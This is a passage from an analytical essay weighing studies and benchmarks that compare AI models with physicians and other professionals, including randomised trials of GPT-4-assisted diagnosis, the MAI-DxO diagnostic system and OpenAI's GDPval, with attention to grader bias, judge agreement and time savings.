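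How a test handles earlier messages can matter more. In 115 of the cases the user writes at least twice, and the second message may make no sense alone. One user asks about a diet for irritable bowels and then asks for a table of permitted foods. According to *MDIA*, a standard testing program passes on only the last message, so the model has to make the table without knowing which diet the user means. *MDIA* estimates that this lowers the score by about 6 points, but its scores for two versions of the system that both used Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by almost 8 (50.6 without the earlier messages and 58.5 with them).

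Changing the grader had a similar effect. TietAI's final version scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, while an earlier version scored 57.8 and 67.4 with the same graders. The system runs on Gemini models, so Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured answers similar to its own. TietAI also revised the system repeatedly after seeing its results on these 525 cases, so its scores are a poor guide to how it would perform on new ones.

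If a more generous grader raised everyone's scores equally, the comparison with physicians would still hold. OpenAI's June 2026 test is better evidence that the models' lead is real. In that test, a panel of physicians preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to those of other physicians. OpenAI describes the test's conversations as representative, so the result also does not depend on selecting hard cases.

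### No physicians revised the models' answers

HealthBench Professional compares models with physicians working unaided. None of its eight launch scores is for physicians who tried to improve a model's answer, so it does not repeat the 2025 revision test with 2026 models.

Physicians who score lower on average can still write the better answer in many individual cases. The p-value for ChatGPT for Clinicians allows a rough estimate of how many. If OpenAI compared the two answers case by case, a standard error of 2.4 points over 525 cases implies that the differences had a standard deviation of about 56 points. If those differences followed a bell curve centred on the model's 15.3-point lead, the physician would be ahead in about 39% of cases. The real differences may not follow a bell curve, and some of the physicians' wins would come from noise in the grading, but the 15-point gap is still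 modest compared with the variation between cases.

The best models' answers also leave plenty to correct. *InclusionMed* groups the rubric criteria by what they assess and gives pass rates for its ten highest-ranked models. The criteria for gathering information and asking for clarification had the lowest median pass rate, 66.1%, and were the weakest group for seven of the ten. A specialist who reads a model's recommendation may notice that it should have asked about kidney function or pregnancy before naming a drug, and could add that question in one sentence. The physicians in this test had no opportunity to make such corrections.

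The result applies more directly to ordinary demonstrations, because the physicians wrote answers as a developer would pay them to, under conditions that few developers would improve on. Fine-tuning GPT-6 Astra to imitate answers like theirs would lower its average on this benchmark from 63.4 towards 43.7.

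## Doctors working with a model in diagnosis and treatment studies

The specialists in HealthBench Professional worked without AI. In other studies, doctors used a model while diagnosing a patient or planning treatment, and researchers compared their results with those of the model alone. This comparison shows whether the doctor adds anything to the model, while comparing doctors with and without the model shows whether the model helps the doctor. Three randomised trials allow a comparison with the model alone, and doctors using the model did not score higher than it in any of them.

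### Two trials of access to GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial with 50 US physicians in late 2023 and published it as *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (*JAMA Network Open*, October 2024). About half the physicians were attendings, who have finished their training, and the rest were residents. Each had an hour to work through up to six cases, which were written summaries of real patients' histories, examinations and laboratory results. All of them could use their normal reference works and search the internet. Half, chosen at random, could also use GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about nine months earlier, while the control group could not use any language model.

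For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing the source of the answer. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

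The trial is known for the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians, but its published test compares GPT-4 with the physicians who did not have it. They scored 16 points lower, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. The gap for the physicians who did have GPT-4 can be estimated from a later study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same six cases to OpenAI's o1-preview and analysed its scores together with the old ones. o1-preview scored 4.4 points higher than GPT-4 and 18.6 points higher than the physicians with GPT-4, which puts GPT-4 alone about 14 points ahead of the physicians who used it. If this estimate is as uncertain as the 16-point gap, it is only just statistically significant. It also depends on just 18 answers from GPT-4, three for each case.

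The trial did not test whether physicians could improve on the answer that scored 92%, because they did not start from it. The researchers got that answer by giving GPT-4 the whole case and all the questions, using a prompt they had refined in advance. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 used such models less than once a month or had barely tried them. Many may never have seen an answer as good as the one the researchers got, and others may have seen a good answer and rejected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists poor prompts, attachment to a first impression and the dismissal of correct suggestions as proposed explanations, and notes that the trial tested none of them.

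Much of the same team also ran a larger trial on treatment decisions, such as what to do about a nodule found by chance on a scan, published in *Nature Medicine* as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 46 physicians with GPT-4 and 46 without it had an hour to work on up to five cases. They received each case in stages and could not change earlier answers when new information arrived. Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, those without it 35.7%, and GPT-4 alone 43.7%.

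The scores are low because expert panels gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, and few people would write all of them down. In the trial's preprint, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

This time GPT-4 clearly helped the physicians, whose adjusted scores were 6.5 points higher with it (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Some of the gain came from writing longer answers, which tended to score higher, and adjusting for length reduced it to 3.7 points. Wrong answers were not penalized, so a physician who copied in several of GPT-4's suggestions could gain points but not lose any. In a separate check for potential harm, the groups differed little, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of the others.

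But the trial does not establish whether the physicians added anything to GPT-4. The confidence interval for the difference between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better. GPT-4 alone scored 7.3 points higher than physicians without it, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

The two trials used the same model at about the same time, but only the physicians in the second did noticeably better with it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, suggests that the results differed because of the task, the information available, the scoring or how doctors used the model. Time spent on each case may also have mattered. Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer per case than the control group in the treatment trial, but slightly less time in the diagnosis trial.

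### Changing who goes first

In a third trial, doctors did not need to write a good prompt. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a customised version of GPT-4 to discuss the six cases from the first trial with doctors. *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2026, but its 70 physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025, when the original GPT-4 was already 21 months old.

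Every physician was told to paste the full case into the system. Twenty-seven saw the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps before they gave their own. The other 43 answered the case first, using only conventional resources, and then pasted in their answers as well. The system produced its own analysis, compared it with theirs and criticised each diagnosis. These physicians could then revise their answers.

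Physicians who answered before seeing the model's analysis averaged 75% on their first attempt and 82% after reading it. Those who saw the model's answer first averaged 85%, and the model alone averaged 87%. Physicians did clearly better with the model than without it, but overall scores did not differ significantly between the two orders of work, or between physicians with the model and the model alone.

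| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 2023 (medians) | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| Treatment, 2023–24 (means) | 35.7 | 43.0 | 43.7 |
| Diagnosis, 2024–25, physician first (means) | 75 | 82 | 87 |
| Diagnosis, 2024–25, model first (means) | 75 | 85 | 87 |

The group that saw the model's answer first came closest to taking a revision test. These physicians had a small advantage over the model. It proposed five diagnoses and seven next steps, but the answer sheet had room for only three of each. Everett and colleagues scored the model alone on its top three diagnoses and the first three steps on its unranked list, whereas a physician could read all seven steps and choose the best three. Even so, the physicians averaged about two points less than the model. With only 30 answers from the model alone, a gap that small could easily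 be chance, but there is no sign that the physicians improved on the model's answers.

Everett and colleagues attribute the larger benefit in their trial than in the first to their collaborative design, because the model alone did about equally well in both. That is plausible, but the physicians also differed between the trials. In the first, 16% had never used such a model, compared with 9% in this one.

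Among the physicians who answered first, 52 of the 146 answers on the final diagnosis and next steps, each worth up to four points, improved after they reconsidered with the model's help, and 12 got worse. The improvements added 102 points in total, and the declines subtracted 13. Some of the gain may have come simply from looking at the case again, as the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without the model. The counts also don't measure how often physicians would have improved or worsened the model's answers.

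The physicians' first answers also influenced the model. Everett and colleagues told it to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answer, but it did not do so reliably. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had seen them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician's initial mistake can therefore bias the model's second opinion.

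### Overriding good advice and catching errors

A doctor who checks a model's answers can make them worse by rejecting correct advice, or better by finding mistakes. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the model is right, $o$ the share of its right answers that the doctor overrides with wrong ones, and $c$ the share of its wrong answers that the doctor puts right. The accuracy of the two together is

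$$A = q(1-o) + (1-q)\,c$$

The doctor improves on the model only if the errors put right outnumber the right answers spoiled, which means that $(1-q)\,c > q\,o$, or

$$\frac{c}{o} > \frac{q}{1-q}$$

In a hypothetical example, a doctor reviewing a model's answers makes 5% of the right ones wrong and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. If the model is right in 60 cases out of 100, the doctor makes 3 right answers wrong and corrects 16 wrong ones, so accuracy rises to 73%. If a better model is right in 90 cases, the same doctor makes 4.5 right answers wrong on average and corrects 4 wrong ones, so accuracy falls slightly, to 89.5%. To improve the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time, a doctor has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, and for a model that is right 98% of the time, more than 49 times as likely.

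The same calculation works for rubric points, and it makes the physicians' results in the treatment trial look worse. GPT-4 alone missed 56% of the points in that trial, so physicians using it had more points to gain than to lose. They still scored no higher than GPT-4 alone. However, they had only about 13 minutes per case, and an exhaustive rubric favors a program that can write a long answer in seconds.

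Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern well beyond medicine in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. Combinations showed losses on decision tasks and gave better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. The experiments had appeared by mid-2023, so nearly all predate GPT-4. The three medical trials fit the pattern, since in each the model alone outscored unaided physicians, and physicians who used it did not outscore it. The third trial also suggests that a better way of working with the model can remove most of the loss.

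The best evidence that doctors give too little weight to good advice comes from radiology. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by a standard measure, but its help did not improve their average accuracy. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, discussed it in a lecture summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The summary attributes the result to automation neglect, meaning that the radiologists gave the model's output less weight than it deserved. They benefited when they were unsure and the model was confident, but uncertain advice from the model made them worse. Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI handle the cases in which it is confident, which would prevent doctors from overriding the answers most likely to be right. Clinicians would handle the rest and see the model's advice only when they are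 unsure.

There is less evidence of doctors catching errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one physician noticed that the model had described a patient as having a fever, although the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F and a fever starts at 100.4 °F. The model withdrew the claim when the physician pointed this out. This illustrates what an expert can contribute, but one example doesn't show how often doctors catch errors. The average scores in the three trials don't show this either, because they combine answers that doctors corrected with answers they made worse.

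### Newer models against doctors without them

The doctors in these trials all worked with versions of GPT-4. Two prominent studies of later models compared the model being tested with doctors working without it, and had no group of doctors who used it.

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, on the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. *Science* published the results in April 2026, when the model was 16 months old. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two attending physicians wrote lists of possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists. When asked to guess whether a person or a model had written a list, one of them answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. A list counted as correct in the following figures if it included the exact diagnosis or one very close to it:

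| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 9 more patients than one physician and 13 more than the other. By admission, when the records contained much more information, its lead over the better physician had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission.

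As in the HealthBench tests, the physicians worked only from text and could not see or question the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to a press release about "emergency room decisions", because the task was to write a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgent a case is and where to send the patient before anyone knows the diagnosis. Two physicians are also a small sample of the profession.

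In a separate experiment on 18 teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss. A model can therefore name the right disease more often than physicians without being better at identifying which diseases a doctor should rule out first.

On the five cases from the earlier treatment trial, the *Science* study reports median scores of 89% for o1-preview, 41% for physicians who had used GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with neither model. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the 55-point gap between o1-preview and physicians with neither model can't be cleanly attributed to the model's superiority. The objection has some force because the rubrics reward every reasonable suggestion and never penalise a bad one. The graders also differed. According to the preprint,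 *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), two physicians who had not graded the original trial marked o1-preview's answers.

Answer length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In the treatment trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points. At that rate, o1-preview would have needed about 18,000 extra characters per case, or roughly 3,000 words, to gain 55 points. The rate comes from physicians' answers and may be different for a model that makes more suggestions per line, but o1-preview's answers probably contained more of the relevant content.

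Microsoft's *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) covers a different part of diagnosis, gathering the facts. Its test is built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or model starts with a brief description, then asks questions and orders tests before deciding on a diagnosis. Each test adds to a running bill. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of physicians who debate what to do next.

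In the June 2025 preprint, physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of their cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963. OpenAI's o3, then two months old, reached 78.6% without MAI-DxO, at $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO reached 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. Most of the lead over the physicians therefore came from the underlying model, and MAI-DxO mainly reduced the cost. The model also had to choose what to ask, which addresses the objection that other studies gave it a complete summary.

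The physicians could not search the internet, open a textbook, ask a colleague or use AI, although a doctor faced with such a rare case would normally do at least one of these. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) notes that only 21 physicians took part and that the research had not yet been peer reviewed. The 20% score is better read as a measure of what generalists can work out from memory about some of the hardest published cases.

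Microsoft's announcement of the preprint, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), described MAI-DxO as more than four times as accurate as the physicians. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians in the peer-reviewed study of 2026. If the system still diagnosed about 85% of cases correctly, the physicians could have scored as high as 42%, double their score in the preprint. The model's lead would still be large, but the preprint's ratio is evidently not a stable measure of how far behind doctors are.

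### The argument that doctors will make AI worse

In August 2026 *JAMA* published a Viewpoint by the physician and bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla, who argue that adding doctors to AI will lower its performance. Khosla's venture capital firm was an early backer of OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the question. The American Medical Association replied that the evidence comes from simulations and that other studies contradict it.

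The trials only partly support Emanuel and Khosla. The gap between doctors with a model and the model alone was large in the first GPT-4 trial, where the doctors had to write their own prompts. It was under one point in the treatment trial and between two and five points in the trial that varied the order of work, and none of these smaller gaps was statistically significant. The trials give reason to doubt that doctors improve a good model's answers, but they don't establish that doctors generally make the answers worse.

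The association is right that the trials were simulations. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the diagnosis cases. Someone had already examined the patient and decided which complaints mattered, so even "GPT-4 alone" relied on a good deal of clinicians' work. In a clinic, a doctor who works with a model may contribute most at that stage, but these trials did not measure that contribution. The emergency study used unedited records, but staff had still written them after seeing the patients.

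Two of the three trials found that doctors did better with GPT-4 than without it. That is a good reason to give doctors the model, but it doesn't contradict the Viewpoint's claim that the model would do as well or better without them. Evidence of weaknesses in the models is more relevant. epocrates' *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, despite strong final answers* (2026) summarises a study which found that 21 models did fairly well at naming the final diagnosis but consistently struggled to list the possible ones. Doctors could improve on the models there if they corrected more answers than they spoiled, which only a trial that includes doctors can measure.

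Trials of GPT-4 can't settle whether doctors can improve on the answers of 2026's frontier models. OpenAI's 2025 revision test used newer models, but it covered chat replies rather than diagnosis. A better model leaves doctors fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overrule by mistake, which suggests that each improvement makes it harder for them to add anything. But doctors are becoming more familiar with these systems, and those in the third trial came much closer to the model's own score than those in the first because the trial changed how doctors and the model worked together. A revision test on diagnosis with a current model, scored change by change, would measure separately how often doctors catch its errors and how often they overrule it when it is right.

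## Blind comparison of professionals' and models' work in GDPval

The doctors in the studies so far answered questions or worked through cases, but most office jobs produce files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks or contracts. GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, compares files that professionals and models made for the same request. At first, judges preferred the professional's file more often than not against every model tested. By December, they preferred GPT-5.2's file more often than the professional's, and in April 2026 OpenAI reported that professionals won only 15% of comparisons with GPT-5.5.

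### How professionals made the tasks

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total earnings. The 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and concierges.

OpenAI accepted about one in ten of the professionals who applied. They needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They wrote requests based on work they had done and supplied a finished piece of work for each request. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times and checked that someone else in the occupation could complete it with the files provided. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI released the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and used these for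 the paper's comparisons.

The professionals estimated that a task takes about seven hours on average. A few very long tasks raise that average. Half of the released tasks take five hours or less, while the longest takes 100 hours.

### One task from brief to verdict

One task comes from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club offers a secondary membership that lets people stay on the property while they buy or build a home there, and the concierges handle the reservations. The task is to make a PDF that explains to the team how to enter a reservation, using two Word files, one with detailed instructions and the other with screenshots. The PDF has to be easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for print and screen.

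The first file explains how the reservation system works, so the person or model doing this task only has to put the steps in a clear order, match each screenshot to its step and lay out the pages well.

Patwardhan and colleagues illustrate the comparison between a professional's file and GPT-5's with the conference poster task. A judge from the same occupation as the professional compares the two unlabelled PDFs, which takes over an hour on average. The judge then decides whether one is better or both are equally good, and explains the choice in writing.

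One such verdict has little effect on a model's final score. Each model attempted every task three times, and three judges graded each attempt, so a model received nine verdicts per task and 1,980 in all.

### Results from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Professional's work preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Spring 2024 | 13.7% | – | – | 86.3% |
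| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | – | – | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – | – | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | – | – | 15.1% |

The GPT-4o figure comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and the Claude Opus 4.1 figure comes from Patwardhan and colleagues. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (OpenAI, 2025) lists wins and ties separately for OpenAI's models, so the other columns can be calculated.

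The share of wins or ties rose by 32.1 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but more of that rise came from ties (17.8 points) than from wins (14.3 points). More ties could mean that the two pieces of work had become closer in quality, or that judges had become more willing to call a tie. The 71% figure for GPT-5.2 includes ties; the model won outright in just under half of its comparisons.

GPT-5.2 was still ahead, because the professionals won only 29.1% of the comparisons. OpenAI also gives GPT-5.2 a score of 61.0% without ties, close to what it would get if half of its ties counted as wins. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 its first model to perform at or above expert level, and the figures support that description for the tasks in this benchmark.

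The 2026 announcements give only a combined figure for wins and ties. If GPT-5.5 tied as often as GPT-5.2 did, it won about 64% of its comparisons outright. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, charts wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so its figure for a model can be lower than OpenAI's.

Other companies' models also scored well in April 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. OpenAI's September 2026 results table for GPT-6 Astra has no GDPval score.

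Small differences between these scores are weak evidence that one model is better than another. If the 2026 results also rest on 220 tasks, and the verdicts on each task tend to agree, the standard error of a score near 85% is about 2.4 points. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 could then be due to chance. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at slightly higher reasoning effort than GPT-5.2, and in the original study more effort raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points.

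### How often the judges agreed

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the judge preferred the model's work, 0 if the judge preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. When two judges graded the same work and gave the verdicts $H_1$ and $H_2$, their agreement was

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

Two judges had an agreement of 1 if they chose the same winner and 0 if they chose opposite winners. The average was 70.8%. Chance alone would produce much of that, since two judges who each picked the professional's work over GPT-5's 61% of the time, without looking at either file, would agree in about 52% of cases.

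Disagreement on this scale doesn't undermine the models' lead, because random mistakes pull a result towards 50%. Suppose one of the two files really is better and each judge has the same chance, $a$, of recognising it. Two judges then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which equals 0.71 when $a$ is about 0.82. If a model's work is better in a share $p$ of cases, judges of this quality prefer it in a share

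$$0.82\,p + 0.18\,(1-p)$$

For GPT-5.2's score of 61% without ties, $p$ is about 67%. Under these assumptions, unreliable judging made the model's lead look smaller than it was.

Mistakes that judges share do not cancel out in this way. All of them might overlook the same wrong formula or be impressed by the same attractive cover page. They might also recognise a model's work and rate it higher or lower because an AI produced it. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude tended to write in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

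OpenAI also trained a grader model, based on GPT-5, to make the comparisons more cheaply. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The grader can't grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that need internet access or a programming language other than Python.

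OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says its automated grader is not reliable enough to replace experts. The GPT-5.2 announcement attributes its result to "expert human judges", but the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 announcements do not identify the judges. OpenAI's earlier practice suggests that experts judged those results too, but this is unconfirmed. If OpenAI used the automated grader instead, GPT-5.5's lead of 4.6 points over Claude Opus 4.7 would be especially doubtful.

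### GDPval-AA ranks models against each other

Scores on GDPval-AA, a benchmark with a similar name, have a different meaning. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models the GDPval tasks along with access to a command line and the web. As Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* explains, it turns the results of blind pairwise comparisons into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If two models have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the share of comparisons that the first should win is

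$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In the original version, Gemini 3 Pro judged comparisons between pairs of models. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, GPT-5.2 led with a score of 1428, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 1399. That gap means GPT-5.2 should win about 54% of comparisons with Claude Opus 4.5. The scores don't measure how either model would do against a professional.

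Artificial Analysis revised the benchmark in June 2026. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the new scale placed the professionals' work at about 1000. On that scale, a model rated 1200 should win about 76% of comparisons with professionals. Version 2.1 uses a panel of judges and fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1600, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Ratings from different versions are therefore not comparable, and none can be used in place of the share of wins or ties awarded by OpenAI's expert judges.

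### Why models lost, and how badly

Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the judges' written explanations by type of failure. The table adds up their detailed categories and gives each as a share of all the work a model submitted:

| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing files, content or visuals, or the wrong format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
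| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Models most often failed by leaving out something the brief had asked for. But the failures in the table affect only 18% of GPT-5's work, while judges preferred the professional's version 61% of the time, so most of GPT-5's losses received none of these labels. In those cases, the professional may have given more useful detail or shown better judgement, which is harder to classify than a missing file.

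The true rate of factual errors may be higher than the low rate reported, because judges can report only the errors they notice. They spent 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do one. A wrong number in a spreadsheet is harder to notice than a missing section, because a judge may have to redo the calculation to find it.

The classification of GPT-5's losses also changed between versions of the paper. Patwardhan and colleagues first attributed them mainly to formatting, but in the later version's figures, failures to follow instructions are much more common than formatting errors.

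In GDPval, other experts rated GPT-5's work in the cases where it had lost to a professional's. Nearly half of the ratings were that the work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. About 26% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and about 3% were "catastrophic", a category for work such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer.

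About 18% of all GPT-5's work was unfit for use or worse, including just under 2% that was catastrophic. The experts rated only GPT-5's losses, so there is no corresponding figure for the professionals.

### How much of the preference is for presentation

Judges could consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and the results by file type suggest that presentation affected their choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint slides, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 reached 36% on Excel files and 22% on plain text. Claude's figures probably include ties, since most of them are close to its overall 47.6%.

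The Decoder argues that judges are probably swayed by neat formatting and strong visuals even when the content is no better, and that plain text removes this advantage. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work. The professionals who did them may have been better at those tasks than the models were. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show judges plain and polished versions of the same content.

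Comparing the two models with each other avoids part of the problem, because both did the same tasks. GPT-5 was eight points ahead of Claude on plain text, but nine points behind on Excel files and about nine behind overall. Patwardhan and colleagues credit Claude with better formatting and slide layout. Presentation may therefore have been worth several points, although Claude may also have built spreadsheets that worked better.

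An experiment with GPT-5's instructions provides more direct evidence. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had severe formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to convert its files to images, check every page and fix any errors. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with severe errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Not all of that gain came from appearance, because the prompt also told the model to check that it had delivered everything the brief required.

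The five-point gain is much smaller than the 32-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. But most of GPT-5's slide decks still had severe errors after the change, so better formatting in later models could have added much more. OpenAI quotes one judge who praised the "surprisingly well designed layout" of GPT-5.2's work.

Appearance is often part of the job. The concierge's brief specifies a branded document that is easy to follow, so a judge who prefers the better-designed PDF is applying the brief correctly.

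### Complete briefs and a single attempt

Judges considered 89% of the released tasks well specified. Many real requests are vaguer, and part of a professional's skill is finding out what the client needs. Patwardhan and colleagues tested vaguer requests by cutting the briefs to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter briefs, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Professionals at work could phone the client for that context, but the experiment collected new work only from GPT-5, so it does not measure how much worse professionals would do with the same short briefs.

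Each attempt was final, with no client comments and no second draft. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before deciding whether a legal brief is the right approach. The benchmark also excludes work that depends on conversations between people, specialised company software, personal data or extensive unwritten knowledge.

Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. These results are from the 2025 models, so they don't show at what task length GPT-5.5 would start to do worse. But professionals still do better than models on whole freelance projects.

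GDPval compares a model's work with one piece of work by one professional. That professional also wrote the brief and knew the background, which should have helped them. But one professional's work is not the best that the profession can produce. If a model has an 85% chance of matching or beating each of three professionals, and the three results are independent, it will match or beat all three only 61% of the time. In practice, a model that does well on a task against one professional will tend to do well against the others, so the real figure would probably be higher, but still below 85%.

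Later models may also have been trained more on this kind of work. The 220 tasks have been public since September 2025, and OpenAI reported at the time that it had trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, with some success. Such training can make a model better at producing office files without improving its work on less clearly defined requests.

### Reviewing the model's work and redoing it

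Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by giving each task to a model first. The professional reviews the result and uses it if it is good enough. Otherwise they do the whole task themselves. Let $M$ be the model's working time, $R$ the time for the review, $H$ the professional's time for the task and $w$ the share of the model's attempts that are good enough. The expected time is

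$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

For GPT-5, $M$ is about 4.5 minutes, $R$ is 109, $H$ is 404 and $w$ is 0.39. The expected time is 360 minutes, which makes the professional 1.12 times as fast as without the model. GPT-5 alone was 90 times as fast, but reviewing its work and redoing tasks removes nearly all of that advantage. With GPT-4o, whose $w$ was 0.125, the professional was slower than without a model, because they spent almost two hours reviewing work that they usually had to redo. Trying the model first saves time only if $w$ is greater than $(M+R)/H$, which is about 0.28 with GPT-5's figures.

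The paper defines $w$ as the share of cases in which judges preferred the model's work, but its value of 0.39 for GPT-5 is closer to the model's share of wins or ties (38.8%) than to its share of clear wins (35.5%). Counting ties makes little difference for GPT-5, which had few of them, but a large difference for GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals, so it needed at most about 37 minutes per task. A professional using it becomes 1.5 times as fast if ties count as good enough, and 1.2 times as fast if only clear wins count. Counting ties is reasonable here, since work as good as a professional's does not need redoing.

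Patwardhan and colleagues also considered a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. The expected time is then $(M+R)/w$, which for GPT-5 is 291 minutes, or 1.39 times as fast as working alone. This figure assumes that attempts are equally likely to succeed on every task. If attempts instead succeeded 70% of the time on half of the tasks and 8% of the time on the other half, the average would still be 39%, but the expected time would rise to 790 minutes, nearly twice as long as working alone. A sensible professional would give up on the second kind of task much sooner. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the formula can also understate the speedup, because people would improve their prompts after each failure and learn to review faster.

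All these estimates assume that the professional judges the model's work correctly. Judges agreed only 71% of the time, so some reviewers would accept poor work and others would redo good work. The estimates also leave out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

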